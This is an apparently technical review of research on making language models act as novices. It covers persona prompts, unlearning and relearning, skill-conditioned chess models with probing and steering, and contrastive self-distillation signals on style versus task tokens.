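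In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether knowledge stored in a model's weights still influences a persona that is supposed to lack it. They paired obscure real products and organisations with invented ones, such as psyllium husk with "Psyllyer humb", and told the model that its persona had never heard of the real one. In 96 questions to each of two models, the persona never claimed to recognise a real item. Yet across five models, personas with the same instruction rated real items with a good reputation 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale than their invented counterparts. Real names may sound better than invented ones, although the difference also appeared among the most plausible inventions. The mismatch between the denials and the ratings matters for the ratio because a novice prompt could easily make "I've never heard of it" more likely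 without removing the influence of what the model has read.

Longer conversations seem to make a model more likely to show knowledge its role shouldn't have. In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026), teachers talked to simulated primary-school pupils with assigned misconceptions. The researchers reran moments when a pupil had shown too much knowledge. In a subtraction task, GPT-5.3-chat broke the pupil's profile again 62% of the time when it was given only the teacher's last question, and 90% when its instructions also included the earlier conversation.

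### Predicting what a particular student will get wrong

In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on records of real students, first on many students together and then on one student at a time. They compared these simulators with GPT-5.4, which received a description of each student in its prompt. The chess data came from games on Lichess, an online chess site. They trained on 100,000 records from 100 players, then on 1,000 records from each of 30 others, and tested the simulators on 5,000 further positions per player.

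| Subject | What counts as a match | Prompted GPT-5.4 | Trained simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, 30 players | The player's actual move | 0.232 | 0.515 |
| English essays, 15 learners | Similar rate and types of error | 0.514 | 0.562 |
| Mathematics, 15 students | The student's actual answer | 0.612 | 0.638 |

The difference in chess is large, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.4 played too well, because the model may just be bad at predicting moves. In one position, three players chose e4, e3 and Bg5, and GPT-5.4 predicted Bg5, e4 and Bh6. Maia-2, a model trained on human games, matched 45.4% of the players' moves. In mathematics, where GPT-5.4 certainly has the necessary skill, training on the students' own records added less than three percentage points.

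Yang and colleagues also tested whether a simulator corrects its mistake after a tutor's advice. The trained chess simulators did so 91% of the time, compared with 72% for GPT-5.4. The test measures usefulness for training tutors more than realism, because a simulator that always accepted the correction would get a perfect score. Real students often stay confused, especially if the advice addresses a misconception they don't have. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) found that models prompted to act as students abandoned their assigned misconception at nearly the same rate whether the feedback addressed that misconception, addressed a different one or only marked the answer wrong.

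Models can make a specific mistake when the prompt describes it. Yeltekin and Bauer (2026), in *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?*, used 60 questions about what short Python programs print. One program uses `and` to check that a list is non-empty and that its first item is 1. Python skips the second check when the list is empty, but a beginner who thinks Python always performs both checks will expect an error. When the prompt described the misconception, six commercial models chose the matching wrong answer 85 to 97% of the time. Qwen3-coder, a model trained specially for programming, did so only 45% of the time and usually gave the correct answer otherwise.

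Choosing that wrong answer takes skill, because the model has to work out what the program would do under a false rule, while a real beginner believes the rule. Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) uses the prefix "As a novice in bioweapons", which doesn't name any misconception, so the model has to supply its own idea of what novices get wrong.

The best counter-evidence comes from weaker models. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated school classes on 631 questions from American national mathematics tests, with prompts for four levels of ability. The share of simulated students who answered a question correctly correlated at up to 0.82 with the real share, much higher than in the Norwegian study. The most realistic classes came from Gemma models, which were worse at mathematics than most of the others. Part of the likeness probably comes from these models'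 own mistakes on hard questions and not from the role. But weakness isn't enough, because Llama-3-8B was about as accurate as the Gemma models and its correlations were only 0.42 to 0.44.

### Making a novice by unlearning

If a model told to be a novice still shows too much knowledge, another option is to train the knowledge out of it first. In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, Song, Guo and Lin (2026) did this with Mistral-7B and multiple-choice questions about Python. They trained the model to give plausible wrong answers instead of correct ones. They varied the amount of unlearning by training on between 10% and 50% of the questions on 16 concepts, then tested the model on other questions about the same concepts.

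The original model's accuracy was about 0.85. It fell to about 0.75 after the lightest unlearning and to below 0.5 when unlearning used 40% or more of the questions. Retraining on the correct answers recovered only part of the lost accuracy, and the remaining gap was larger after heavier unlearning. Lessons from a second model acting as a coach also recovered part of the loss.

This method gives a more adjustable novice than prompting does, but not necessarily a more realistic one. Song and colleagues report in the abstract that it produces more novice-like answers than prompting, but their results don't include that comparison, which they list as future work. They also had no data from real students. In their example of a misconception, the model explained that a Python keyword hides an error message for security reasons. The wrong option it had just chosen gave the same reason, so the model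 may have been defending its choice instead of expressing a belief.

Training on wrong answers can also teach a model to choose wrong answers while the right ones remain in its weights. The incomplete recovery after retraining on a few hundred questions is some evidence against this, but that much retraining may not restore everything the weights contain.

### What the student learns from a pretended novice

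A model told to be a novice may imitate a novice's manner without making a novice's errors. In *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025) told seven models to solve school word problems like a pupil who is bad at mathematics, using prompts that described hesitation, finger-counting and careless errors. OpenAI's o1 still got 99% right, the same as without a persona. But its reasoning as a weak pupil read very differently from its reasoning as a strong one, with a contrast of 2.7 on a scale from 1 to 3. In self-distillation, a student trained on those answers would learn to hesitate but still reach the correct result.

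Claude 3.5 Sonnet behaved differently from o1. Its score fell from 99% to 74% when it played the weak pupil, and to 27% after a further prompt to make its answers fit the role better. These are older models, but the results show that the same novice prompt can produce a target full of mistakes with one model and almost none with another.

Even a teacher that really lacks the knowledge would not solve the problem, because a student trained to match it can keep what it already knew. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's probabilities on text in both languages, until the two were nearly indistinguishable. When they then trained both models on Korean text, the bilingual model recovered its Korean much faster than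 the English-only model learned it. The same happened when they tried to remove multiplication and division. A network that started from random weights and learned to match the English-only model showed no such advantage.

The student's starting weights therefore matter as well as the target. ELM starts from a copy of the knowledgeable model, which is the setup in which the hidden knowledge survived. Starting from random weights would avoid this but take much more compute. Even then, a model pretending to be a novice would be a poor teacher, because the new network could learn any knowledge the pretense fails to hide.

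A better novice target might come from beginners' own writing. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright et al., 2026) found that models without chat tuning predict people's next lines in real conversations better than chat-tuned models told to act as the user. The paper measured wording and variety, not knowledge. Still, an untuned model that has just read a beginner's forum posts could give more realistic probabilities than a chat model told to be a beginner.

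### Why novice prompts still lower test scores

In the Wharton trial, low-knowledge prompts lowered some models' accuracy on difficult exams. The models may still have had the knowledge, since removing the prompt restores their scores without any training.

The test's difficulty helps explain why the drop appears there and hardly at all among the simulated fifth-graders. Suppose a novice prompt lowers the log-odds of the right answer by 0.4. On a hard question that the model would otherwise get right with probability 0.60, the probability falls to 0.50, a drop of ten points. On an easy question, it might fall from 0.974 to about 0.96, a drop of about one point. Real beginners, though, make many mistakes on questions that are easy for a model.

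The ratio can therefore contain some information about which answers are right, mostly on questions where the model was already unsure. On easier questions, the novice prompt changes the model's manner more than its answer. ELM's 35-point fall in biology is hard to explain as imitation of such a novice, and may depend more on the exponent of 500. Running the original Zephyr-7B on the same questions with only the novice prefix would help settle this. If it still scored close to 64%, the trained model would have fallen far below the novice it was supposed to copy.

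## Chess models that can be set to a skill level

When a model writes as a novice would, it is hard to tell whether it lacks the relevant knowledge or just doesn't use it, because nobody can list what a novice in a field like virology knows. In chess, by contrast, players have ratings, computers can judge the quality of a move, and a short program can check whether a position contains a particular threat. Chess moves also have no vocabulary, hedging or layout, so strong and weak players' moves differ much less in style than their writing would. Some differences remain, such as which openings they prefer.

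Stockfish is a chess program far stronger than any human, but its play at lower skill levels can reveal little of that strength. According to *Mixture of Masters* (2026), these levels only make it choose a worse move from its list of candidates more often, without limiting how far ahead it searches. At level 0 it plays like an intermediate amateur, even when its search has found a much better move.

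### What a rating measures

Elo ratings predict the results of games. The difference between two players' ratings is a logarithm of odds:

rating difference = 400 · log₁₀ [S / (1 − S)]

Here S is the stronger player's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a win. A 200-point difference means a score of about 76%, and a 400-point difference means odds of 10 to 1. Ratings run from about 500 for beginners to 3000 for the best professionals.

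A chess model can take a rating as an input. In *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained a model called Allie on 91 million games, each labelled with both players' ratings. They tested several versions of Allie and an older model in 7,483 games against people on Lichess. When its rating was set to match its opponent's, the basic version was roughly a fair match for players below 2100. It performed at 1134 against players rated about 1100, but only at 2136 against players rated about 2500. Another version, which also searched ahead and did so for longer in positions where people think longer, performed at 2528 against the strongest group.

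The skill setting therefore tracked actual playing strength over a wide range, which persona prompts have not been shown to do. At the top of the range, the basic version could not play at the level of a 2500 label without extra computation.

### Skill inferred from the moves alone

A model can also learn to estimate skill without labels. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained language models to predict the next character in the written moves of 16 million games, without including the players' ratings. A linear probe on the larger model's activations classified players as below 1550 or above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy.

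The comparison is easy because the two groups are at least 500 points apart. A probe on an untrained network reached 69.3%, so some of the signal must be easy to read from the text, perhaps from the choice of opening. When the probe estimated ratings, its average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for the untrained network.

Karvonen then built a skill vector the same way Fuentes and Mueller built their expertise vector, by subtracting one average from another. The averages came from 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones, rather than from invented users' claims about themselves. The table shows the larger model's win rate (%) against Stockfish level 0 over 5,000 games at each setting.

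| Starting position | Vector subtracted | No change | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 11.9 | 69.6 | 72.3 |
| After 20 random moves | 5.9 | 16.7 | 43.2 |

In games that began with random moves, adding the vector multiplied the win rate by 2.6, equivalent to a gain of about 230 rating points. From the normal starting position, adding it raised the rating by only about 23 points, while subtracting it lowered the rating by about 490.

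Karvonen's explanation is that random moves look like beginners' play, so the model predicts more beginner-like moves. The probe classified 99.4% of games with random openings as low-skill, which supports this. Scrambled positions also hurt human masters' recall, but the vector's success shows that the model had some ability it wasn't using.

Normal positions left less room for improvement. The average rating in the training games was 1690, which Karvonen thinks was already above the model's ability. Persona prompts have similarly uneven effects in tuned language models, where an expert prompt adds little accuracy and a novice prompt can reduce it by more.

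These results support the recognition claim for chess. The model learned a signal that matched players' measured ratings, and changing a closely related direction in its activations changed how well it played.

### Blunders that a higher setting corrects

Maia-2 lets researchers look more closely at what happens inside a model set to a low skill level. Tang, Jiao and colleagues trained it on 169 million games to predict a person's move from the position and both players' ratings (*Maia-2*, 2024). The ratings fall into 11 categories, from below 1100 to 2000 and above. Maia-2 is no longer the best model of this kind. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that it predicted 52.0% of human moves on one test set, while its successor, Maia-3, predicted 57.1%.

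A chess version of the expert–novice ratio is a move's probability at the highest skill setting divided by its probability at the lowest. In about 27% of positions, the probability of the best move rose at every step from the lowest setting to the highest, so that move's ratio must be above 1. In the other positions, the probability fell at least once, though it may still have ended higher than it began.

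*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) used Maia-2 to test two explanations for weak play. A low setting might stop the model from encoding important facts about a position in its activations, or the model might encode them as usual but give them less influence on its move. The model's weights are the same at every setting, so the setting cannot remove anything stored in them.

They gave the model's two players the same rating and ran each position at all 11 settings. They kept positions where the model's first choice changed from a worse move to the best one as the rating rose, and never changed back. They also required the move chosen at the lowest setting to be a blunder, meaning it cut the chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. This left 1.15 million positions.

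Many weak players probably share these blunders. *Transcendence* (2024) found that a model trained only on games below a certain rating can outplay the people in those games if it favours its most likely moves, because different players make different mistakes. But in the positions Jiao and colleagues selected, the most likely move at the lowest setting is a blunder, so the model predicts that many weak players will make the same mistake.

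Next, they wrote programs to check each position for 172 concepts. Most concern a single square, such as whether the opponent has a piece there with more attackers than defenders. The rest include forks, pins and threats to the king. In 93.6% of the selected positions, the high-setting move dealt with at least one concept that the low-setting move did not.

Linear probes detected the concepts about equally well at every skill setting. Their average accuracy was 96.0% after the first of the model's two transformer blocks and 95.9% after the second, compared with 50% for guessing. For a typical concept, accuracy varied across settings with a standard deviation of 0.57 percentage points.

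Training a separate probe for each setting could hide a change in how the model encodes a concept, so Jiao and colleagues also tested probes from one setting on another without retraining them. Probes from the highest setting were about 93% accurate at the lowest. Most of the information therefore stays in the same form when the rating changes.

### What the probes could miss

Part of this result is unsurprising given Maia-2's design. One part of the network turns the board into features before the rating has any effect, and the transformer blocks then add to those features, so a simple fact about the board could pass through the blocks unchanged even if the model never used it to choose a move.

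Knowledge that takes more calculation may depend more on the skill setting. When Tang and colleagues probed Maia-2, Stockfish's overall evaluation became easier to read as the rating rose, while simple facts, such as whether a player had two bishops, did not. A low setting may therefore leave every threat encoded but make the model's estimate of who is winning less accurate. Jiao and colleagues deliberately left out concepts that depend on looking several moves ahead.

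Evidence from Maia-3 also suggests that the skill setting changes more than the model's last step of computation. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, removed the output of each of the model's 128 attention heads in turn, at ratings from 700 to 2500, and measured how much the model's score for a move changed. As the rating increased, the average depth of the heads that mattered rose by 0.88 layers out of eight for knight moves that attack the king and queen at once, and by 0.52 to 0.55 layers for similar moves by other pieces.

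One early head contributed about the same amount at every rating. Two deeper heads contributed four to eight times as much at the highest rating as at the lowest, and together they accounted for 30% of the total effect on these knight moves. At low ratings, the deeper heads may do the same calculation with less influence on the move, or may not do it at all. Probes for simple facts about the board could not distinguish these possibilities.

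### Retraining only the last layer

A probe shows that information is present, but not that the model could use it to choose a better move. To test whether Maia-2 could, Jiao and colleagues retrained only its last layer, which turns 1,024 numbers into a score for each move and contains 8.2% of the model's parameters. They trained a separate copy of the layer for each of the 71 concepts that had at least 500 suitable positions, using the best move as the target.

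They also tried steering, which requires no retraining of Maia-2. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a long list of features that are mostly zero, to find the features most associated with each concept. They then multiplied these features by between 2 and 20 as the model ran. The table shows the percentage of positions kept out of training on which the model chose the best move.

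| Rating setting | Unchanged | Random features amplified | Concept's features amplified | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4 | 16.3 | 42.7 | 82.8 |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3 | 45.6 | 57.3 | 85.4 |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1 | 62.9 | 69.8 | 87.0 |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9 | 78.1 | 81.9 | 88.3 |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4 | 89.4 | 90.7 | 91.2 |

The retrained layer closed most of the gap between weak and strong settings, even without examples from the weak settings. When Jiao and colleagues trained it only on activations from the highest setting, it still chose the best move 80.0% of the time at the lowest settings.

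However, the layer was trained on the right moves, and the choice of positions gave it a hint. A position counted for a concept only if the best move dealt with that concept. If the concept is a poorly defended enemy piece on e5, the best move captures on e5, so a layer trained on such positions could learn to favour captures on that square. The test positions passed the same filter, and the unchanged model had no such hint. Steering has a similar advantage, because the researchers chose which concept to amplify.

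From the second rating band up, a layer trained for one concept did worse than the unchanged model on positions selected for other concepts. Jiao and colleagues take this as evidence that the training had not simply made the model a stronger player in general. They are right, but we would expect the same result if each layer had learned to rely on its hint.

A useful control would be to apply the same training to positions that Maia-2 gets wrong at every skill setting. If accuracy rose just as much on those positions, the new layer would be learning chess from the examples. A much smaller rise would mean that the training was mainly recovering moves the model could already find at a higher setting.

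The same weights produce the best move in these positions when the rating is raised, and the probes can detect the relevant threats at every rating. Even without the retraining result, this shows that the low setting leaves a good deal of knowledge in place, though perhaps not every calculation based on it. That counts against the strong form of the capability claim, as does the biology knowledge that Jang and colleagues recovered after Erasure of Language Memory. Jiao and colleagues did not train a copy of Maia-2 to match its low setting, but their results suggest that such a copy could learn to blunder by changing only its last layer, while the earlier layers still encode the threats.

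### Prompts without real ratings

Maia-2 learned how players rated 1100 play from millions of their games. Language models have no such labeled data for the prompt "You are a novice". Jiao and colleagues warn that telling a language model to imitate a skill level does not establish that it has done so.

Even in chess, telling a model what skill level to play at does not always change how well it plays. In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) trained a chess model to follow written descriptions of playing style, using only games by strong players. Its rating was 1794 without a prompt. The prompts "Play like an 800 rated player" and "play badly on purpose" made no measurable difference, because the training data had no descriptions paired with weak play. Describing specific bad habits did make the model weaker, and telling it to bring its queen out early and push random pawns lowered its rating to 1637.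 The earlier language model in *ChessGPT* (2023) also responded little to ratings in its prompt.

Written prompts work better when real ratings accompany them in training. In *UniMaia*, Siu and Istead (2026) trained a model on prompts that included players' actual ratings, and its move probabilities changed fairly smoothly as the rating in the prompt rose. When the prompt gave a rating far below those in training, the model's play regained some strength, probably because it was built on a strong chess network that the training left unchanged. A novice prompt for a language model probably falls between these cases, since many people online say they are beginners but nobody has measured what they know.

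Badanin's training method also shows a risk in using this kind of ratio as a target. He trained the model to increase the probability of a real game given its own description, divided by the probability of the same game given another game's description. In some early runs, the model increased this ratio by making the game very unlikely under the wrong description. It also became worse at predicting the game under the right one, and its strength fell by 50 to 145 points. A stronger penalty for predicting the real moves badly helped prevent this. Training a model to raise its expert–novice ratio could go wrong in the same way, if its novice answers got worse while its expert answers got no better.

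Accurate labels don't guarantee much benefit from the subtraction either. In *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026), a chess engine labelled plausible but losing moves, and the model learned to produce them in response to a separate prompt. Steering away from that prompt raised accuracy on chess puzzles from 31.8% to 40.9%. But a model trained only on the best moves reached 39.9% without steering, so most of the gain only recovered accuracy lost by training on bad moves.

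## Which words carry the signal when a model teaches itself

Researchers could find out whether the expert–novice ratio consists mostly of style by adding up the contributions of different kinds of word. They have done this for a closely related ratio that uses a worked solution to a mathematics problem instead of a persona.

### A solution in place of a persona

On-policy self-distillation is a form of on-policy context distillation in which only the teacher sees a correct solution to the problem that the student is attempting. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, introduced one of the first versions in January. Their teacher's prompt contains the problem, a reference solution and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way, but the teacher never writes anything. It only computes how likely it would have been to write each token of the student's attempt.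 In the simplest version, the training signal for the token y at position t is

A_t = log P(y | problem, solution, earlier tokens) − log P(y | problem, earlier tokens)

Training makes the token more likely if A_t is positive and less likely if A_t is negative. Neither PRISM nor DUET scores an unaided attempt in this way.

If the model were given an expert prompt instead of the solution, A_t would be the expert half of the expert–novice log-ratio for one token. The model without a solution takes the place of the novice.

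Zhao and colleagues got better results by comparing the two copies' probabilities for every possible next token, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ P_teacher(w) · log [P_teacher(w) / P_student(w)]

This is the same log-ratio, averaged over the words the teacher might choose. After 100 training steps, Qwen3-1.7B's average score on three mathematics competitions rose from 37.1% to 42.5%, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 61.8% to 63.4%.

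### Style words and mathematical words

Zhao and colleagues then compared the divergence at style words, such as "maybe", "wait" and "therefore", with that at mathematical words, such as "prime" and "equation". Qwen3 models have an optional thinking mode that writes out long working before the answer. With this mode off for both copies, the mean divergence in Qwen3-8B was 0.56 at style words and 0.05 at mathematical words. Across three model sizes and every combination of modes, the mean was 5 to 13 times as large at style words as at mathematical words. These averages come from only ten problems.

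*RLCSD* (Pan, Tao and colleagues, June 2026) reports a similar measurement with broader definitions. Its task set contains digits, operators, LaTeX commands and a short list of words such as "factor" and "integral". Its style set contains spaces, line breaks, punctuation, connectives ("so", "because"), hedges ("maybe", "perhaps"), signposts ("step", "answer") and common function words ("the", "if", "no"). All other tokens are neutral. The average absolute value of A_t was 0.263 on style tokens and 0.083 on task tokens. Seeing the solution therefore typically changed the probability of a style token by a factor of about 1.3 and that of a task token by a factor of about 1.09.

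The two sets don't separate style from substance perfectly. "If" and "no" can change what a sentence asserts, while some LaTeX commands only affect layout. The average for task tokens may also be low despite a few large values. Once a model has written "12 × 12 =", both copies give "144" a high probability, so the signal there is close to zero whether or not the solution matters elsewhere. If the solution changes the attempt at only one or two decisive numbers, those will barely raise the average over all the digits.

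Style still affected training. Pan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with four existing self-distillation methods, and its answers to mathematics problems became shorter with all four. Two of the methods also became unstable, and the share of correct answers dropped sharply. This is probably because the teacher, a copy of the model with the solution in its prompt, has little need to explore and so gives words like "wait" a low probability. The student learns to leave these words out too, although it still has to find the answer by itself. According to *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of these methods, one team found that such teachers lowered the accuracy of thinking models by up to 17% in relative terms.

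Some style words affect how well a model reasons in writing. "Wait" often begins a correction, so a model that stops writing it may also stop checking its work. A change that seems to affect only register can therefore reduce capability, which makes register and capability harder to separate in written reasoning than in a sentence about capsids.

Style also matters when the teacher is a different model. Pan and colleagues trained a small model with each of two teachers. The teacher with the higher average math score (34.9%) differed from the student mostly at words like "The", "If" and "Thus", and the student trained with it reached 15.7%. The other teacher scored 32.5% but differed mostly at digits, symbols and words like "subsets", and its student reached 20.7%.

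### Why a cap on the signal can backfire

Zhao and colleagues tried to limit the influence of style words by clipping, or capping each word's term in the KL sum at a fixed value. Clipping prevented a collapse in accuracy in their test on Qwen3-1.7B, and many later methods copied it.

*When Clipping Reverses Correction* (Huang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) proved that the cap can push the student away from its teacher. Suppose only two words are possible. The teacher gives "wait" a probability of 0.4 and "so" 0.6, while the student gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The term for "wait" is 0.4 · log(0.4/0.2), or about 0.28. With a cap of 0.05, it counts as 0.05, and small changes in the student's probabilities no longer affect it. Only the term for "so" still changes, and it shrinks as the student gives "so" more probability. Training therefore pushes "wait" below 0.2, even though the teacher gives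 it 0.4.

Huang and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice by training Qwen3-4B in four pairs of runs that differed only in whether they used the cap. The capped runs produced 25 to 450 times as many answers that ended in a repeating loop. In one pair, the capped model kept repeating an arrow symbol where its teacher was more likely to start a piece of text. Some uncapped runs also lost accuracy on competition problems, so the cap explains only part of the damage. The setup also differed from the original because the teacher passed on probabilities for only its 128 most likely tokens.

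A cap limits the signal from the words that differ most between the two copies, whether or not they are stylistic. These could include the one number that the student got wrong.

### Subtracting a wrong solution

Pan and colleagues remove style by subtraction instead. Their method, RLCSD, scores the student's attempt twice, once with a correct solution in the teacher's prompt and once with a wrong one:

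C_t = log P(y | problem, correct solution, earlier tokens) − log P(y | problem, wrong solution, earlier tokens)

The wrong solutions come from the student's failed attempts. Both prompts use the same template, which introduces the text as a "reference solution" and labels its result "Correct final answer" even when it is wrong. If having any solution makes the teacher brief and confident, that effect appears in both terms and largely cancels. The student's probability cancels completely, leaving a ratio of the same model's probabilities under two prompts, like the expert–novice ratio.

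One wrong solution is an unreliable comparison because there are many ways to be wrong. If the student made an arithmetic slip and the wrong solution is based on a misreading of the question, the teacher may assign the student's tokens low probability whether it is given the correct solution or the wrong one. When Pan and colleagues deliberately chose the least similar wrong solution, the average of C_t had the wrong sign for 51% of incorrect attempts. Averaging the probabilities over several wrong solutions (four in the main experiments) reduced this to under 8%. For correct attempts, the average was positive 98.9% of the time, even with one randomly chosen wrong solution.

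These figures support a version of the truth claim, that the log-ratio between two prompts can distinguish right attempts from wrong ones when the prompts match in form and differ in correctness. The signal from a correct solution alone seems to distinguish them less well. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) cites a study in which the loss per token was indistinguishable between correct and incorrect attempts, and much of the signal fell on stopwords and punctuation.

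The subtraction substantially narrowed the gap between style and task tokens. In training, RLCSD combines C_t with a reward for a correct final answer. The reward determines whether an attempt's tokens become more or less likely, and C_t adjusts only the size of that change. The table shows average scores for Qwen3-4B on three sets of competition problems and on logic puzzles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth.

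| Training | Mathematics | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.5 | 60.1 |
| Reward only | 77.0 | 63.1 |
| Zhao and colleagues' method | 76.2 | 61.9 |
| The same, with a wrong solution subtracted | 77.2 | 62.8 |
| RLCSD without the subtraction | 74.8 | 61.5 |
| RLCSD | 78.4 | 68.2 |
| RLCSD without the reward | 75.7 | 62.4 |

Within RLCSD, the subtraction added 3.6 points in mathematics and 6.7 on the puzzles, and answers kept their length during training. It added only about a point to the method of Zhao and colleagues. The subtraction also depended heavily on the reward, because without the reward the model scored barely higher in mathematics than before training.

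### The contrast without the reward

In *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers*, Baumann, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the contrast alone. They trained Qwen3-4B towards a teacher given a correct solution, away from a teacher given a wrong one, or both at once. With equal weights, the combined signal is half of log [P(y | correct solution) / P(y | wrong solution)].

Each half alone mostly changed how the model wrote. In the mathematics experiments, training towards the first teacher made answers shorter and raised accuracy on the training problems, but not on the test problems. Training away from the second teacher made answers steadily longer, until they hit the length limit and accuracy collapsed. Before the collapse, a model that started with thinking mode off began to think anyway. Its scores rose sharply but stayed below those it already got with thinking mode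 on.

The combination steadily improved test scores without responses growing uncontrollably long, including in a version of the model that has no thinking mode. This seems to contradict the last row of the table, but the settings differed in several ways. Baumann and colleagues trained only on failed attempts, so they still needed to know which answers were right.

One experiment tested whether the signal has to fall on particular words by shuffling its values among the tokens of each answer to an anagram-grouping puzzle. After 50 steps, training accuracy was 62.2% with the shuffled signal and 85.5% with the original. The two prompts therefore help identify which tokens in an answer deserve credit.

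The styles did not always cancel, however. At the start of training on the anagram puzzle, the model wrote about 6,000 tokens of thinking per answer. This grew to about 12,800 when both solutions in the teachers' prompts included their full working, and shrank to about 1,200 when neither did. Both prompts omitted the working in the second case, so a perfect subtraction should have removed the omission's effect on length.

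### A teacher that loses facts before grammar

Attention Smoothing produces the opposite pattern, with more of the signal on facts than on function words. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning* (Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues, March 2026) proposed it as an unlearning method. As in ELM, the student learns to match a weakened teacher on texts about the unwanted subject. Here the teacher is the original model with its attention flattened and no persona or other special prompt.

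Attention determines how much a model draws on each earlier token when it processes the current one. The model computes a score for each earlier token and turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The method divides the scores by a temperature τ before they become weights. With scores of 4, 2 and 0, the weights are normally 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, but at τ = 2 they become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These more even weights make it harder for the teacher to pick out the one name in a question that would trigger a memory.

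Zare Zade and colleagues tested this on a model that had memorised questions and answers about 200 invented authors. GPT-4o labelled each token in the answers as factual or functional (words such as "is" and "the"). As τ rose, the loss (the negative log-probability of the correct token) increased much more on factual tokens than on function tokens. This increase is itself a log-ratio, comparing the normal model with the flattened one:

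increase in loss = log P(token | normal attention) − log P(token | flattened attention)

Comparing a model with a weakened copy of itself can therefore give most of the weight to factual words. This is partly expected because grammar usually makes function words easy to guess, while the model can only get an invented author's birthplace from memory. The reliance on memory also makes the comparison useful, since the weakened copy has trouble retrieving the fact, whereas a model playing a novice can retrieve it and only has to sound unsure.

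After the best version was trained to forget a tenth of the authors, its score for forgetting rose from 3.2 to 78.7 out of 100, while its score for general usefulness fell only from 75.9 to 73.8. Flattening just layers 6 to 8 worked nearly as well. On a set of news articles, the method was better at removing wording than facts. One version cut word-for-word recall from 57.9 to 8.8, below the 20.2 of a model that had never seen the articles. Its score on questions about their content fell from 64.4 to 46.8, still above the other model's 32.8.

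Flattened attention would be a poor substitute for a novice in other respects, because it disrupts recall of whatever the text is about, even what a beginner would know. ELM's developers could still use it as a control by replacing the novice prompt with a flattened copy and comparing which words change most.

### A proposal: expert prompts in the same register

RLCSD's subtraction suggests a way to reduce the influence of register on the expert–novice ratio. The following design is a proposal, and none of the papers above tests it. Instead of an expert and a novice, it compares experts who write in the same register but differ in what they know about the subject. One prompt could be "You are a professor of virology writing an encyclopedia article about how viruses protect their genes". The others would be identical except for the field, with professors of astronomy, linguistics, economics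 and civil engineering. As in RLCSD, averaging over four outsiders would reduce the influence of any one field's habits:

M(w) = log P(w | virologist) − log [¼ · Σ P(w | outsider k)]

All five professors should write formally and with similar confidence, so those features should largely cancel out. ELM's optional comparison between experts in bioweapons and experts in biology is a partial version of this approach, but a biologist knows a lot about bioweapons.

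Field vocabulary would not cancel, because a virologist is more likely than an economist to write "capsid", whether or not the rest of the sentence is true. But two physicists, one still studying gravitational waves and one who left the field ten years ago, would share nearly all their vocabulary. They should disagree only about what has changed since, such as the point on which Collins was out of date.

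The two-by-two test would show whether the new contrast is better. A successful contrast would greatly reduce the effect of register and leave the effect of truth about the same. If both effects fell to zero, the model would be treating the virologist as no more likely than the outsiders to say true things once their styles matched. This could easily happen, because models often give characters knowledge they shouldn't have.

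### What a persona does not supply

The results from mathematics apply only partly to personas, because a worked solution can contain an answer that the model would not have found, while the prompt "You are a professor of virology" contains no facts about virology. When RLCSD subtracts the shared style, the difference between a right answer and a wrong one remains, but the same subtraction in the proposed contrast may leave only field vocabulary.

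Much of the benefit of putting a solution in the teacher's prompt may not come from the information in the solution. Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, gave the teacher a solution to a different problem and told it not to treat that solution as a hint. The table shows Qwen3-8B's accuracy with thinking mode off.

| Competition | Before training | Solution to the same problem | Solution to another problem |
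|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 28.5 | 45.0 | 55.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 21.0 | 32.2 | 42.9 |
| HMMT 2025 | 11.8 | 16.2 | 25.6 |

The unrelated solution worked better on all three, so the gains did not depend on the teacher having the answer. Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B scored 75.8% on AIME 2024 with thinking mode on and no extra training, so the model may have been recovering an ability it already had. An expert persona might help a student in the same way, by changing how it works through a problem, so a higher score after such training would be weak evidence that the persona had added knowledge.

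RLCSD also relies on a program that checks final answers and sorts the solutions into right and wrong. Nobody sorts the personas' answers this way, so if the model's virologist persona shares a common mistake, the contrast will reward it. Developers could supply the distinction between right and wrong by adding a reference passage to each prompt, with the two passages written in the same style but one accurate and the other containing altered facts. But someone would have to know which passage was accurate, so the training signal would no longer come from the model alone.
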